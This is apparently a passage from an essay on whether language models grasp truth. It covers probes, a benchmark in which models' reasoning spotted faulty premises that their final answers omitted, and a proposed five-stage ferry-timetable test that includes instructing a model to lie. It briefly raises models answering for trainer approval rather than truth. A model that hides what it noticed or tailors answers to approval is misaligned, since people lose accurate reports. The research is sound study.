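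All four criteria are matters of degree, and none is enough on its own. For example, a probe could be accurate and coherent while tracking "true and widely believed" rather than truth alone. Use is the hardest criterion to test because a belief can affect behaviour in many ways. A liar relies on true beliefs as much as an honest speaker does, so an experimenter can't just check whether a model's statements match the probe's output.

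Existing models do fairly well on accuracy and coherence, and the best probes now work across many subjects. There is weaker evidence that models use what these probes detect. For instance, when a researcher silenced attention heads that Gemma 2 2B used for both facts and flattery, the model judged facts just as well as before.

A model could satisfy all four criteria without having the concept of truth, much as a dog can have accurate and useful beliefs without it. The model's representation is closer to the concept than the dog's beliefs are, because it applies to sentences, including ones the model is only reading. To establish that the model has the concept, experiments would also have to show that it uses this representation to judge what other people say and to recognise its own mistakes.

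### When does a failure count?

People who can add sometimes get a sum wrong because they are tired. In such cases, linguists and psychologists distinguish competence (what someone can do) from performance (what they do on a particular occasion). Noam Chomsky made the distinction famous in the 1960s to explain why fluent speakers make grammatical mistakes.

*RPCBench* (2026) found many cases where models had an ability but didn't show it in their answers. It asked models for recommendations in requests that rested on a faulty premise. In 6,625 of 31,172 responses from seven reasoning models, or 21%, the written reasoning identified the faulty premise but the final answer didn't mention it. A study that looked only at the final answers would have recorded these as failures to notice the faulty premise.

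However, a defender of the models could use this distinction to explain away every false statement, contradiction and missed error as a failure of performance, and then no evidence would count against the models. To prevent this, the defender has to say what interfered with the ability and show that the failure goes away when the interference does, without giving the model a hint. For example, prompting models with "Wait" to correct their mistakes is a fair test only if the same prompt leaves their correct answers unchanged.

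Critics of the models have to follow the same rules. A success can also mislead, as Clever Hans showed, but a critic who attributes a success to a shortcut should identify the shortcut and show that the model fails when the shortcut no longer works.

A failure of performance can still count against a model's understanding of truth, because having the concept includes using it. If a model could distinguish true from false only when an experimenter reminded it to, we should credit it with a limited grasp of the concept at most.

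### A test that shortcuts would find hard

Most of the tests described so far check one ability at a time, so a model might pass each with a different trick. A better test would have several stages that use the same invented facts, so that the answer at one stage affects what is correct at the next.

Suppose an experimenter writes a current timetable for an invented harbour. The ferry leaves at ten, takes 40 minutes and carries geese free of charge. An old poster says that it leaves at noon, and 20 passengers' letters say the same. In half of the trials, she swaps the two times. The test then has five stages:

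1. **Learning.** She asks when the ferry leaves and when the passengers think it leaves. The answers are ten and noon.
2. **Lying.** She tells the model to deceive a rival ferry owner about the departure time but to answer his other questions truthfully. He asks whether the ferry leaves at ten or at noon.
3. **Finding a lie.** The model reads a transcript in which a clerk checks the timetable, then tells a tourist that the ferry leaves at ten, takes 20 minutes and carries geese free. The model has to identify the false part, and say whether the clerk was lying or mistaken.
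4. **Repairing it.** The model corrects the clerk's statement and advises the tourist, who wants to catch a 10:30 bus on the other side. She would arrive at 10:20 if the clerk were right, but she will really arrive at 10:40 and miss it.
5. **Insistence and evidence.** The tourist says, "I'm sure it takes 20 minutes," and the model should keep its answer. The experimenter then supplies good evidence that the crossing does take 20 minutes, and the model should change its answer.

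In one version of the evidence, the harbour master's records show that the timetable contained a misprint and the crossing has always taken 20 minutes. The clerk's statement was therefore true when he made it, although he was trying to deceive the tourist. In the other version, a faster boat came into service after the clerk spoke, so his statement was false when he made it. The tourist will catch her bus in both versions. To answer correctly about both the bus and the clerk, the model has to distinguish what is true now, what was true when the clerk spoke, and what he believed.

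| Stage | Rival explanations it removes |
|---|---|
| Learning | The model remembers the answer from its training, or gives the answer that most people believe |
| Lying | It avoids the most common answer, or answers everything badly after an instruction to lie |
| Finding a lie | It picks whatever sounds odd, such as the geese, or the detail it lied about itself |
| Repairing it | It copies a number from the timetable without working out what the change affects |
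| Insistence | It gives in whenever someone disagrees |
| Evidence | It never changes its answer, or it replaces the answer without reconsidering what it said about the clerk |

Memorising the test wouldn't help a system. If the experimenter chose each of six details at random from 20 possibilities, the test would have 64 million versions.

She should also check whether the model's mistakes are consistent with each other. Suppose it misreads the crossing time as 14 minutes. If it relies on one picture of the facts, it will correct the clerk's "20 minutes" to 14 and tell the tourist that she will catch her bus. Both answers are wrong, but they follow from the original mistake. If the model used a separate trick at each stage, there would be no reason for its mistakes to match. Counting only correct answers would miss this evidence and would confuse a model that misread a number with one that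 doesn't understand truth.

The experimenter can also look inside the model. The same probe should work at every stage, including while the model is lying. If she edits the internal activity so that it marks "The crossing takes 40 minutes" as false, the model's verdict on the clerk and its advice to the tourist should both change.

A model could pass all of these tests by reporting what its trainers would have marked correct. The experimenter could tell the model that an examiner will mark its answers by the old poster. If the model then says noon when asked plainly, it is giving the answer the examiner would approve. But if it says ten, it may only be giving the answer its trainers would have approved, since they would presumably have trusted the timetable. Questions about the harbour can't show whether the model is following the truth or its trainers' approval, because the trainers would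 judge those questions correctly. Researchers need questions that the trainers got wrong but the model had enough evidence to get right.

Researchers have run versions of most of these stages, but separately and usually on different models. Passing the combined test would be strong evidence that a model had the concept of truth, except to those who agree with Searle that no program can understand anything.

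### What understanding truth would not imply

A model that understood truth could still be inaccurate or dishonest, as people often are. It could also lie on request without intending anything. Lying and deception are usually defined in terms of intention, but *Position* (2026), a critique of research that describes AI misbehaviour in human terms, notes that researchers have no agreed way to define intention for a model. They often measure a stand-in, such as whether the output is misleading.

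Passing all five stages also wouldn't show that the model was conscious. None of the stages tests whether the model experiences anything, and the definition of the concept used here doesn't include experience. Philosophers who think that real understanding requires consciousness would refuse to call this ability understanding. They could still agree with Cappelen and Dever about everything the model can do, so part of the disagreement would be about the word "understanding". Cappelen and Dever attribute nearly every other mental state to models but deliberately leave consciousness out of their argument.

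A model's own statements wouldn't settle whether it understands truth. Many models will discuss their supposed consciousness, but *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) finds little argument or evidence for taking such claims seriously, even though it regards today's models as more than "stochastic parrots" that merely recombine text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, also treats models' self-reports as weak evidence, and separates the question of understanding from that of consciousness. A model's training text is full of people describing their experiences, so the model would learn to produce such descriptions whether or not it had any experiences.
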